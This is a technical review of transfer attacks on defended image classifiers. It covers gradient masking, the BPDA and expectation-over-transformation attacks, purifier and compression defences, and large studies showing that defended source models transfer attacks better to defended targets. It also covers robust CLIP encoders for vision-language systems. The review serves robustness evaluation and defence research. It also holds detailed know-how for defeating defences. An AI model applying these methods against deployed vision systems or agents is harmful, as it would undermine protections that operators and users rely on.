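*Ensemble Adversarial Training* formally defines a black-box attacker much as Meng and Chen define a grey-box one, but in its main experiments the source was either an undefended network or a defended one with a different architecture from the target. Nobody retrained the defended Inception v3 to test how well attacks on a true local copy transfer. A copy would probably have the same misleading curvature, since the same training produces it, so a plain single-step attack would work poorly on the copy too.

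The attacker could fix the attack on the copy by adding a random step, but Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks with this step transferred at a much lower rate. The attack that works best on the copy may therefore not work best on the target. An attacker with a copy needs an attack that works on both the copy and the target, and the experiments do not identify one for these networks.

### Ensemble adversarial training

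In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues' defence, the defender computes some of the adversarial training examples on other networks with fixed parameters. Curving the loss around the training images doesn't weaken those examples, so the network being trained has to learn to classify them.

This made the networks more resistant to transferred attacks. Under the worst of a range of attacks from undefended networks not used in training, the error rate fell from 40.8% to 34.0% for an Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% for an Inception-ResNet v2. Errors on clean images rose slightly, to 23.6% and 20.2% respectively. The gradients also became more informative: a single step on the Inception v3 now reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7%. Direct attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, still worked about as well as before.

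The undefended sources in this test resemble those used in training, which favours the defence. Tramèr and colleagues also tried something closer to a local copy, transferring attacks between two Inception v3 networks trained on examples from slightly different groups of models. They report that the target was not vulnerable to these attacks, but give no figures. Their theoretical guarantee covers only future attacks that are, on average, not much stronger than those used in training.

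The same defence did well in a 2017 competition where attackers could not query the defences. The Inception-ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The eventual winner, a different defence, had the same average in the final round, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some of the attacks. A defence can therefore have a high average accuracy over many transferred attacks even if one of them defeats it.

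### Defences that break the gradient by design

The misleading gradients in single-step training were an accident, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines defences whose design makes gradients unusable. It distinguishes three causes. Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others are random, so the gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. The rest pass the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, seven relied on one of these effects. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

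Gradients can also vanish in networks that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers that read marks on ballots and found some so confident that their gradients were rounded to exactly zero by the computer's limited-precision arithmetic. Changing the attack's loss function solved the problem.

Transfer also beat the designers' own direct attack on thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding jumps from one row to the next, so its derivative is zero or undefined. The designers combined it with adversarial training and attacked it by searching over the encoded values. On CIFAR-10, with a maximum change of 0.031 per pixel, this direct attack left accuracy at 80%, while attacks transferred from an adversarially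 trained network without the encoding reduced it to 67%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then replaced the jumps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient, and their direct attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

### Input transformations

Guo and colleagues chose their transformations partly because they are hard to differentiate. The two strongest transformations are also random. Total variance minimisation discards about half of the pixels at random and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest. Image quilting rebuilds the image from 5-by-5 patches, choosing each at random from the ten most similar patches in a library of a million from clean images.

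An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 40% to 60% of images attacked on that same network after random cropping, and 30% to 40% after either of the other two transformations. Retraining the network on transformed images helped greatly. With quilting, a retrained ResNet-50 was 70% accurate on clean images and 64% to 66% accurate on images attacked on the ordinary network, across four attack methods.

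Guo and colleagues also computed attacks on the retrained networks, again leaving the transformation out of the source model. At the same average distortion, accuracy with quilting fell to between 31% and 40%. Using the retrained weights in the source model therefore made the attacks much stronger, even without the transformation. The standard attacks follow gradients, and quilting has no derivative, so they could only run on a source model that left it out.

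Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy to 0% with an attack that included the transformations. They used a distortion at which Guo and colleagues' strongest defences had kept over 60% accuracy, and they made the classifier choose their target wrong class every time. They note that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the defender does it. A grey-box attacker knows this but might have a different patch library, and their attack did not test how much that matters.

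### Attacking through a step with no gradient

The attack on the transformations combines two methods. The first, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call backward pass differentiable approximation, handles steps that have no useful derivative. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the system to get its output, and a backward pass, which works back from the output to find how each pixel affected it. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces the problematic step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

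If a transformation g returns an image close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity, which treats g as if it changed nothing:

∇ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

An oblivious attacker computes the classifier's gradient at x. An attacker with a local copy of the defence differs only in computing it at the transformed image, and so learns at every step which changes have survived the transformation. Each step is slightly wrong, and the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

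The forward pass must use the real defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that, for two defences, using the smooth substitute on both passes was many times less effective or did not work at all. An attack on a local copy may fail for the same reason if the copy replaces an awkward step with an approximation on both passes. If the step has no secret parameters, the attacker should run it exactly as the defender does and approximate only its gradient.

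The second method, expectation over transformation, deals with randomness. If t is a random transformation, the attacker follows the average gradient over many draws:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n)·Σ ∇ f(tⱼ(x))

Using fresh draws at every step matters. One of the seven defences randomly resizes and pads the image. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. With new draws at each step, they reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack had to work ten times out of ten to count as successful.

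Both methods work on a local copy as well as on the target. For example, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) computes gradients through a source model's image-cleaning step and averages over that step's randomness before transferring the attack.

### If transfer beats a direct attack, suspect the attack

A white-box attacker can do anything a transfer attacker can, including training an undefended model and attacking that. The best white-box attack must therefore succeed at least as often as the best transfer attack. If an experiment finds the opposite, the direct attack has missed adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to look at the images where only the transfer attack succeeded and find out why the direct attack failed.

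Other warning signs can be found by testing the defended model alone. More steps should not make an attack weaker, and neither should a larger distortion limit. With no limit, an attack should always succeed, if only by turning the image into a real example of another class. Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. The adversarially trained Inception v3 failed the check on steps, because an attack with a random start and one gradient step beat an attack with two gradient steps.

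These checks can reveal a weak direct attack, but passing them doesn't prove that the attack is strong. It may beat every transfer attack a researcher tries and still be far from the best possible.

An attacker with a local copy of the defence can also train an undefended model, so a researcher who tests only attacks from the copy may underestimate this attacker. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image, so that the defence fails on an image if any attack succeeds. With two source models, an image counts as broken if either the copy or the undefended model produces a working attack. Averaging the two success rates would hide cases in which the sources succeed on different images.

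Their advice on choosing source models is therefore broader than Carlini and Wagner's in 2017. They suggest starting with a model as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an ordinary network, they also recommend trying the network without them, because standard attacks reliably find high-confidence adversarial examples on it. They also suggest trying an adversarially trained network and attacking several sources at once. The undefended source is useful here because its gradients don't depend on the defence. Its advantage can also vary with the attack. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), defended sources work better on average against defended targets, but two attacks on ImageNet work better from an undefended source.

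### Compression as a defence

Räber and colleagues tested all these possibilities on their compression defences. Lossy compression discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's changes. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under PGD attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Compression method | No attack | Gradient of the classifier alone | Gradient through the defence | Identity on the backward pass | Trained stand-in on the backward pass |
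|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

Hyperprior, a neural network trained to compress images, is a clear case of gradient masking. An attacker with full access to its gradients achieved nothing, while an oblivious attacker who ignored the defence reduced accuracy to 27.2%. Running the full-access attack for 400 steps instead of 10 didn't help. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, the attack did about as badly, so the true gradient contained almost no useful information.

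The forward-only attacker, who can run the defence but not differentiate it, did far better than the white-box one. Replacing the defence with the identity on the backward pass reduced accuracy to 3.2%. In the strongest attack, Räber and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate the defence's outputs and used its gradient, which reduced accuracy to 0.02%. This network resembles a local copy, but the attacker still ran the real defence on the forward pass, which a grey-box attacker could not do.

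The first two attacks rank in the opposite order against the other three methods. HiFiC and CRDR produce more natural-looking reconstructions by adding plausible textures where compression has removed detail. Gradients through these defences were informative, and attacks that left out the defence barely worked. An undefended source therefore works well against Hyperprior but poorly against HiFiC, although both are learned compression methods.

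The table's comparison with the trained stand-in is uneven, because that attack took 100 steps and the ordinary direct attack only 10. In a separate test on 5,000 images, 100 direct steps reduced CRDR's accuracy to 8.9%, well below the 26.6% under the stand-in attack. At a maximum change of 16/255, CRDR's accuracy was 8.0% under the stand-in attack and 13.9% under the direct one, which led Räber and colleagues to suspect some gradient masking. But 100 direct steps reduced accuracy to 2.5%, so the direct attack may simply have stopped too early.

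A further experiment found that an exact copy of the defence can be a worse source than a simplified one. Repeating JPEG compression 50 times had seemed to strengthen the defence, since an attack computed through all 50 rounds left accuracy at 67.9%. An attack computed through a single round reduced the accuracy of the same 50-round defence to 7.1%. One round removes most of what 50 rounds remove, and its gradient is still usable. The transfer check might not have clearly revealed this weakness, because attacks that ignored the defence left accuracy at 60.8% even against a single round, not far below the 67.9% from the direct attack on 50.

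Simplifying the defence does not always work, though. Räber and colleagues tried the trained stand-in on a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step. On 100 images, accuracy was 69% under attack and 68% without one. They think the stand-in failed to capture how much the diffusion model's output varies from run to run. Differentiating through a shorter version of the defence and averaging over its randomness reduced accuracy to about 20%, but attacking 64 images took two high-end graphics processors two days.

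## Transfer between defended and undefended models across 181 networks

Most of the comparisons so far involve one defence or a handful of networks, and whether a defended source helped depended on the defence and the attack. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2025), Lucas Fenaux, Christopher Srinivasa and Florian Kerschbaum ran a much larger study, with nine transfer attacks on 163 target models, using both defended and undefended sources. On average, defended sources worked better than undefended ones against defended targets, and the reverse held for undefended targets. The defended sources were not copies of the targets' defences, however, so the study is only an indirect test of Carlini and Wagner's claim.

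### How the study chose its models and attacks

Fenaux and colleagues gathered 190 trained image classifiers. The 98 undefended ones came from public collections of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the 92 defended ones came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. Nine were incompatible with at least one attack, which left 181.

Eighteen models served only as sources, because testing an attack on its own source would have been a white-box attack. CIFAR-10 had four undefended and three defended sources, with 12 undefended and 66 defended targets. ImageNet had eight undefended and three defended sources, with 68 undefended and 17 defended targets.

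Fenaux and colleagues used only three defended models per dataset as sources, because using every one would have taken too much computing. They ranked the defended models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of mostly white-box attacks that RobustBench uses for its own ranking, and chose the least robust, the median and the most robust for each dataset.

All nine attacks were untargeted and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which are RobustBench's limits. Eight were designed to transfer. The ninth was AutoAttack, run on the source model instead of the target.

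The paper reports each target's total error under attack, including images that the target misclassifies even without an attack. Without an attack, the average error is 6.0% for undefended targets and 12.3% for defended ones on CIFAR-10, and 24.2% and 28.3% on ImageNet. The figures below subtract these averages, leaving only the error that the attacks add.

### Average results

The table gives the added error in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks.

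| Targets | Undefended sources | Least robust defended source | Median defended source | Most robust defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |

Against defended targets, the median defended source added 3.5 times as much error as the undefended sources on CIFAR-10, and 2.5 times as much on ImageNet. In the shorter conference version of May 2026, Fenaux and colleagues average the three defended sources and get ratios of 3.2 and 2.4.

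When the target is undefended, undefended sources transfer better than defended ones, and the gap is much larger in percentage points than for defended targets. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who wrongly assumes that the target has a defence, and uses the median defended source, adds about 50 points less error than one who assumes correctly. Wrongly assuming that the target has no defence reduces the added error by about 6 points.

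The defended and undefended sources differed in more than the defence. The undefended sources were those each attack's designers had used, or a default set, and Fenaux and colleagues did not match them to the defended sources by architecture. But if the defended sources had simply been better networks for crafting attacks, those attacks should have transferred better to both defended and undefended targets.

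### One attack in detail

The most effective attack on defended targets was VNI-FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign method with changes meant to help it transfer. At each step it updates a running direction g and then the image x:

g ← μ·g + (∇L(x̃) + v) / ‖∇L(x̃) + v‖₁

x ← Π( x + α·sign(g) )

The factor μ controls how much of the earlier direction the attack keeps. The attack computes the gradient at a look-ahead point x̃, where the image would end up if it continued in the current direction. The correction v is the average gradient at random nearby images minus the gradient at the image itself. The look-ahead and the correction are both meant to stop the attack from relying on a gradient that holds only at one point on one model.

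VNI-FGSM raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 targets from 12.3% to 15.7% with undefended sources, and to 29.5% with the median defended source. The table compares it with the four other attacks that did best against defended targets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended sources | CIFAR-10, median defended source | Ratio | ImageNet, undefended sources | ImageNet, median defended source | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
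| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 17.19 | 5.1 | 1.67 | 8.07 | 4.8 |
| PGN | 3.74 | 16.02 | 4.3 | 1.88 | 7.66 | 4.1 |
| Admix | 4.25 | 15.56 | 3.7 | 2.15 | 7.61 | 3.5 |
| AutoAttack | 1.59 | 12.77 | 8.0 | 0.92 | 4.75 | 5.2 |
| OPS | 4.61 | 10.12 | 2.2 | 3.67 | 6.77 | 1.8 |

The paper's text gives smaller multiples for VNI-FGSM, "roughly 4×" on CIFAR-10 and 3.86× on ImageNet. Each is the increase divided by the starting figure. On CIFAR-10, (17.19 − 3.40) / 3.40 is about 4.1, which is one less than the ratio of the two results.

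On both datasets, the attacks that did best from undefended sources gained the least from switching to a defended one. This is partly because a small starting figure makes for a large ratio, but OPS, the best attack from undefended sources, also gained the fewest points of the five. Comparing attacks only on undefended sources would therefore put them in the wrong order, because OPS comes last of the five on CIFAR-10 when the source is defended.

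The paper's best-known figure is that tests using only undefended sources can underestimate transfer attacks by a factor of 3.73. This compares the best attack of each kind. From undefended sources the best was OPS, with 4.61 points, and from the median defended source it was VNI-FGSM, with 17.19:

17.19 / 4.61 ≈ 3.73

This is a reasonable estimate of what a capable attacker gains from access to defended sources, because such an attacker would also choose the best attack for each source. The ratio of 5.1 for VNI-FGSM alone is a better measure of the effect of changing the source. On ImageNet, the same comparison of best attacks gives 8.07 / 3.67, or about 2.2. The paper reports 2.15 because it takes the figure from a game in which the defender sometimes uses an undefended model.

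Benchmarks still commonly use undefended source models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review comparing many transfer attacks, computes its ensemble attacks on four undefended networks and tests them on several defences.

### Attacks that do not fit the pattern

On ImageNet, BIA and SSAH worked better against defended targets when the source model was undefended. They added 1.0 and 1.5 points of error from undefended sources, but from the median defended source they made the targets very slightly more accurate. Fenaux and colleagues ran the original code with few changes and think a programming error is unlikely. BIA and SSAH were the weakest attacks in the study, so an attacker would have little reason to use either.

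LGV is a more informative exception. It trains the source further at a high learning rate, saves the weights at several points, and attacks the saved versions together. From the median defended source, LGV added 85.9 points of error to undefended CIFAR-10 targets, almost as much as from undefended sources (92.5). No other attack added more than 24 points from that source. But LGV added only 6.4 points against defended targets.

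Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes the source's robustness. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on defended ImageNet models, had already tested this idea. Ten LGV versions of a defended network all had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another attack, GHOST, makes small random changes to the network's connections without retraining it, and ten GHOST versions of the same network kept an average accuracy of 51.5%.

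The difference carried over to the targets. Against Swin-L, a defended transformer, GHOST succeeded 8.2% of the time and LGV 1.6%. Both attacks started from the same defended weights, so this is some evidence that the source's robustness helps, rather than its architecture or original training data. The two attacks also differ in other ways, but LGV did better than GHOST against the same target when the sources were undefended.

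### Whether a more robust source is better

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether the most robust defended models make the best sources. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, split the ranking into ten groups, and randomly picked one model from each. They used each of the ten to attack all the other defended CIFAR-10 models. For every attack, the correlation between the source's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor.

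The experiment found no clear relationship, but it could easily have missed a moderate one, because with only ten sources a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. In the main experiment, the five strongest attacks all did worst against defended targets when they used the least robust source, on both datasets. However, each level of robustness had only one model, so something else about that model could explain the result. For the weak attacks LGV, BIA, SSAH and CDTP, the least robust source was the best one on CIFAR-10.

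Within RobustBench, then, the choice between a defended and an undefended source had a clearer effect than the choice among defended sources.

### Defended sources are not local copies

The defended models came from many different papers, and the attacker did not try to match a source to any particular target's recipe. The results show that even an attacker who knows only that the target has a defence can benefit from a defended source. An exact copy of the target's defence might do better, but the study did not test one.

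Even so, the defences probably had much in common. The nine RobustBench models that Djilani and colleagues used as targets all rely at least partly on adversarial training. In many of the larger study's source-target pairs, both models may therefore use some form of adversarial training, and the results may not apply to a defence that works differently, such as MagNet.

An older experiment came closer to attacking a local copy of the defence, because its source and target networks had the same architecture and differed in their starting weights. According to Fenaux and colleagues, Taesik Na and others noticed in 2017 that an iterative attack transferred better between adversarially trained networks. They tested two architectures, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used the observation to motivate a new defence, but did not study the observation further.

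### Why the added error is still small

The best combination against defended CIFAR-10 targets, VNI-FGSM from the median defended source, raised their error by only 17 points. By contrast, Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack from copies of MagNet succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried.

A tighter limit on distortion does not explain the difference, because the attacks in the newer study could make changes nearly four times as large. Carlini and Wagner's examples had a mean L2 distortion of 0.45. The newer study allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by that amount gives an L2 distortion of about 1.74.

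Carlini and Wagner's attacker had the real classifier and needed to copy only the small networks in front of it. But adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so an attacker without its parameters has to transfer the whole attack.

The defences also differed in strength. MagNet's designers accepted that a white-box attacker would defeat it, whereas many adversarially trained models withstand white-box attacks on a large share of images. In *RobustBlack*, white-box AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255 succeeded only 25% to 51% of the time against the nine defended models. The success of a transfer attack should be compared with those rates rather than with 100%.

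### An earlier benchmark on ImageNet

Djilani and colleagues reported the same overall pattern about a year before the study of 181 models. They first tested attacks from undefended source models, with perturbations limited to 4/255. The strongest attack, TREMBA, which also queries the target, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 89.6% of the time but an adversarially trained one only 3.6%. Giving TREMBA four times as many search steps raised the second rate to only 5.2%. They concluded that even simple adversarial training stops most such attacks.

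They then repeated the attacks with defended sources. For most attacks the source was a defended WideResNet-101-2, which they compared with an undefended WideResNet-101-2 so that the architectures matched. This makes the comparison cleaner than the larger study's, but it covers only five targets. The table gives the success rates of VNI-FGSM.

| Target | Undefended source | Defended source | White-box AutoAttack |
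|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 61.1% | 16.5% | not given |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 1.4% | 12.3% | 50.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, defended | 0.8% | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L, defended | 0.7% | 8.9% | 26.0% |
| Mix of a defended and an undefended model | 2.5% | 7.6% | 25.5% |

On Swin-L, changing the source raised VNI-FGSM's success rate from about 3% of the white-box rate to about a third of it. The mixed target combines the outputs of an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one. Of the four defended targets, it was the most vulnerable to attacks from the undefended source and the least vulnerable to attacks from the defended one. This is what we would expect if attacks from each source mainly fooled the component model that resembled that source.

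Across all attacks, defended sources raised the success rate by an average of 6.4 points against defended targets and lowered it by about 35 points against the undefended ResNet-50. LGV gained little or nothing from defended sources, as did UAP, which looks for a single change that works on every image.

An attack called BASES had the highest success rate against Swin-L, at 12.6%. It attacks several sources at once and adjusts the weight given to each by querying the target and using its outputs, so it is not a pure transfer attack. Its sources included Swin-B, a smaller network of the same type that the same researchers had defended in the same way, which makes this the closest the benchmark comes to attacking a local copy.

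BASES beat every attack from the single defended source by 2 to 4 points on the three targets that use this defence. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, which has a different defence, it did worse than the best single-source attack (12.0% compared with 14.4%). Attacks may therefore transfer better from a source that shares the target's defence than from one with a different defence. But Swin-B was also the most robust source, and its architecture resembles that of some targets, either of which might explain the results instead.

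Djilani and colleagues also measured the cosine between the source's and target's gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images. Defended targets had gradients closer to those of defended sources than to those of undefended ones, even when the models differed greatly in architecture and size. The alignment rule of Demontis and colleagues would predict this.

The two studies agree on the direction of the effect but differ in emphasis. Djilani and colleagues doubt that using a defended source is a good way to adapt an attack, because the best success rate was still only about 12.5% and the same source works badly against undefended models. Fenaux and colleagues emphasise that earlier tests had made defended models look several times safer than they were. A defender who measured 1% success from an undefended source would have underestimated the rate by a factor of ten, but the model would still have resisted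 most transfer attacks at this limit.

### A study in which defended sources did better on average against both kinds of target

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) reached a different conclusion about undefended targets. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, with a fast method that uses each gradient computation to update both the network and the adversarial examples. They used published weights for the ordinary versions.

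The transfer test used eight source models, the defended and undefended versions of four small networks. The 16 targets were the defended and undefended versions of eight larger networks. The attack, MIG, averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and it could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The test measured the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images.

| Targets | No attack | Undefended sources | Defended sources |
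|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |
| Undefended | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |

Against defended targets, undefended sources added about 16 points of error, while defended sources added about 51. This roughly threefold difference is similar to the average in the 181-model study, but the effect in points is much larger. This may be partly because the defended sources were closer to local copies, since one team had trained all the defended networks by the same general method.

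Attacks also transferred better when the source and target shared an architecture. Among the defended models, attacks from convolutional sources left convolutional targets with an average accuracy of 9.0% and the one transformer target with 19.3%. Attacks from the transformer source reduced accuracy to 6.9% on the transformer target, but only to 23.8% on the convolutional targets.

The other likely reason is the size of the attack. Awad and colleagues trained their models against changes of at most 2/255 but allowed the attacker 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that untargeted attacks at 16/255 can succeed by spoiling the image, even if the models share no particular weakness. Spoiling the image cannot be the whole explanation here, because attacks from undefended models had the same limit and did far less damage to the defended targets. But changes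 computed on a defended model may remove more of what makes an object recognisable. Awad and colleagues found that a defended DenseNet classified an ostrich by its head, body and legs, while the undefended version relied more on feathers and background.

On undefended targets, defended sources did 6 points better than undefended ones in this study but far worse in the other two. The most likely explanation is that the defended sources differed in how robust they were. Springer and colleagues had already found that slightly robust sources transfer better to undefended targets, and *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* notes that models trained against larger changes do not show this benefit. A training limit of 2/255 is fairly mild compared with the changes RobustBench models are meant to resist, which are 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

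The attack limit may also matter. A strongly defended source resists many attacks at 4/255, so the attacker may find few images that fool even the source, whereas the larger changes allowed at 16/255 can fool it. None of the three studies varied the source's training and the attack limit separately, so they cannot show how much each contributed.

Against some undefended targets, a closely related undefended network was also a better source than a defended one, which was more robust but resembled the target less. Attacks from an undefended DenseNet-121 left an undefended DenseNet-201 with 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for attacks from a defended DenseNet-121. The same was true between two sizes of EfficientNet (14.4% compared with 22.9%) and two sizes of transformer (33.9% compared with 39.5%).

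## How much of the defence the copy must share: purifiers and robust image encoders

An attacker may know what type of defence a system uses without knowing its exact details. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Hanrui Wang, Ruihao Zheng and colleagues tested how useful that knowledge is by comparing systems that differ only in one part of the defence. Attacks computed through one simple image-cleaning method fooled systems using eight others 58% to 96% of the time. Attacks on question-answering systems with robust image encoders also transferred, but at much lower rates.

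### What the two components do

A purifier cleans each image before it reaches an existing model, as MagNet's reformer does. Some purifiers only blur or compress the image. Diffusion purifiers add noise to drown out the attacker's changes, then remove the noise. The defender doesn't have to retrain the model, which is convenient in large systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts purifiers in front of an AI agent that chooses products using pictures of web pages.

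A robust visual encoder instead replaces part of a system. Systems that answer questions about images usually have an encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers called embeddings; a projector, which converts the embeddings into a form the language model accepts; and the language model itself. The encoder is often CLIP, a public network trained to match images with captions. CLIP is easy to attack. In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), changing each pixel by at most 2/255 reduced the accuracy of a system using CLIP from 75.7% to 34.7% on one set of questions.

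Defenders can make CLIP more robust by training it further on adversarial examples. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes two ways to do this. TeCoA uses labelled images and teaches the encoder to match an altered image with the name of its correct class. FARE needs no labels, and keeps the embedding of an altered image close to the one that the original CLIP gives the clean image:

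minimise E[ max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

Here φ is the new encoder and φ₀ is the original CLIP. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that a defender can put a FARE encoder into a larger system with little loss of accuracy on clean images, because the embeddings stay similar. A third method, SimCLIP, also works without labels.

### Changing only the purifier

In the purifier experiment, every system computes f(g(x)), where g is its purifier and f is an undefended ResNet-50 shared by all systems. As in Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet, the attacker has f but not the target's purifier, and cannot query the target.

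Wang and colleagues attacked 500 photographs with PGD, using 40 steps and changing each pixel by at most 4/255. At every step they averaged the loss over five random runs of the source's purifier. They counted any wrong class as a success. Differentiating through a full diffusion purifier often takes too much memory, so the main source used DDIM, a faster diffusion method, with only three denoising steps.

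The table shows each target's error rate. The first column is the rate without an attack, and the second is the rate under an oblivious attack on the classifier alone.

| Target's purifier | No attack | No purifier in source | Mean filter in source | Diffusion in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% (direct) | 51.4% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 100% (direct) | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 100% | 96.2% |
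| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion (diffusion) | 7.6% | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 4.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense (diffusion) | 4.4% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

Adding the diffusion purifier to the source raised the average over the eight purifiers from 16.5% to 79.5%. The paper's headline figure of 80.4% also includes the undefended classifier.

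These rates probably include some errors that the systems would make without an attack. The paper states that every system classified all the test images correctly before the attack, but it also reports clean accuracies of 87% to 98% for systems with purifiers. Randomness in the purifier can't explain the mean filter's 13% error rate on clean images, because a mean filter is deterministic. If the same images were used throughout, the oblivious attack on DiffPure added about one percentage point of error, while the attack through the diffusion source added almost 59.

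The shared ResNet-50 could also explain the transfer. Wang and colleagues reply that, if it did, attacks would transfer well whichever purifier the source used. But with a mean filter in the source, the attack fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. The shared classifier therefore doesn't explain the transfer by itself, though the transfer may still depend on it. No experiment changed the purifier and the classifier together, and an attacker who had to copy both would probably do worse.

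Targeted attacks give some evidence that the perturbations did more than degrade the images. With a limit of 16/255, attacks from the diffusion source caused the eight targets to output the attacker's class 62% to 97% of the time, compared with at most 6% for the oblivious attack. Untargeted attacks from the diffusion source at the same limit succeeded every time on every target, so they can't be used to compare the defences.

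### How crude the purifier's copy can be

The source did not have to reproduce the target's cleaning process in detail. SSNI sets a noise level for each image and DCDefense varies it within an image, but the source did neither. Attacks made on a source with one denoising step fooled DiffPure 57.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for three steps and 64.0% for five. Averaging over randomness mattered more than the number of denoising steps, since the three-step source achieved only 49.0% when the attacker used a single random run at each step of the attack.

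The attacker did need a gradient through the purifier. An attack that used the diffusion source on the forward pass but treated it as the identity on the backward pass fooled DiffPure only 15.8% of the time, though it reached 81.8% against Gaussian noise and blur. The identity is a poor approximation because diffusion purifiers considerably alter even clean images.

The number of time steps of added noise, an important property, varied little, since the source and four of the five diffusion targets all used 150. The paper doesn't specify whether the source and targets used the same pretrained diffusion network. If they did, the attacker already had most of the defence's trained parameters, and the results are weaker evidence about a defender who trains a private network.

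### Do purifiers leave the same pixels exposed?

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to "shared adversarial sensitivity", meaning that different purifiers let changes through at the same places. They map these places by adding random noise of 16/255, up or down, to every pixel value. They use five noise patterns and average ten runs of the purifier for each. A location gets 0 if the purifier's output there barely changes, and −1 if the output always moves in the same direction even though the noise does not. All other locations get +1, because the noise still affects the output unpredictably. They measure the similarity of two purifiers as the cosine between their maps, which was positive for every pair.

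This is weak evidence that the purifiers leave the same pixels exposed. Two matching values of −1 raise the cosine as much as two matching values of +1, so purifiers that smooth the same pixels can look similar even if they leave different ones exposed. The cosine is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks through the diffusion source fooled the mean filter 94.2% of the time, while attacks through the mean filter mostly failed on diffusion purifiers.

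To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues add that a good source should leave few pixels exposed. An attack through a strong purifier must use changes that survive strong cleaning, and these usually survive weak cleaning too. An attack through a weak purifier can use up distortion on changes that a stronger one removes. This explanation fits the purifier results better than similarity does. It would also explain why the diffusion source did better against filters and JPEG (91% on average) than against other diffusion purifiers (73%). MimicDiffusion, the diffusion purifier most vulnerable to attacks through the mean filter, was also the most vulnerable to the oblivious attack, so it may clean less thoroughly than the others.

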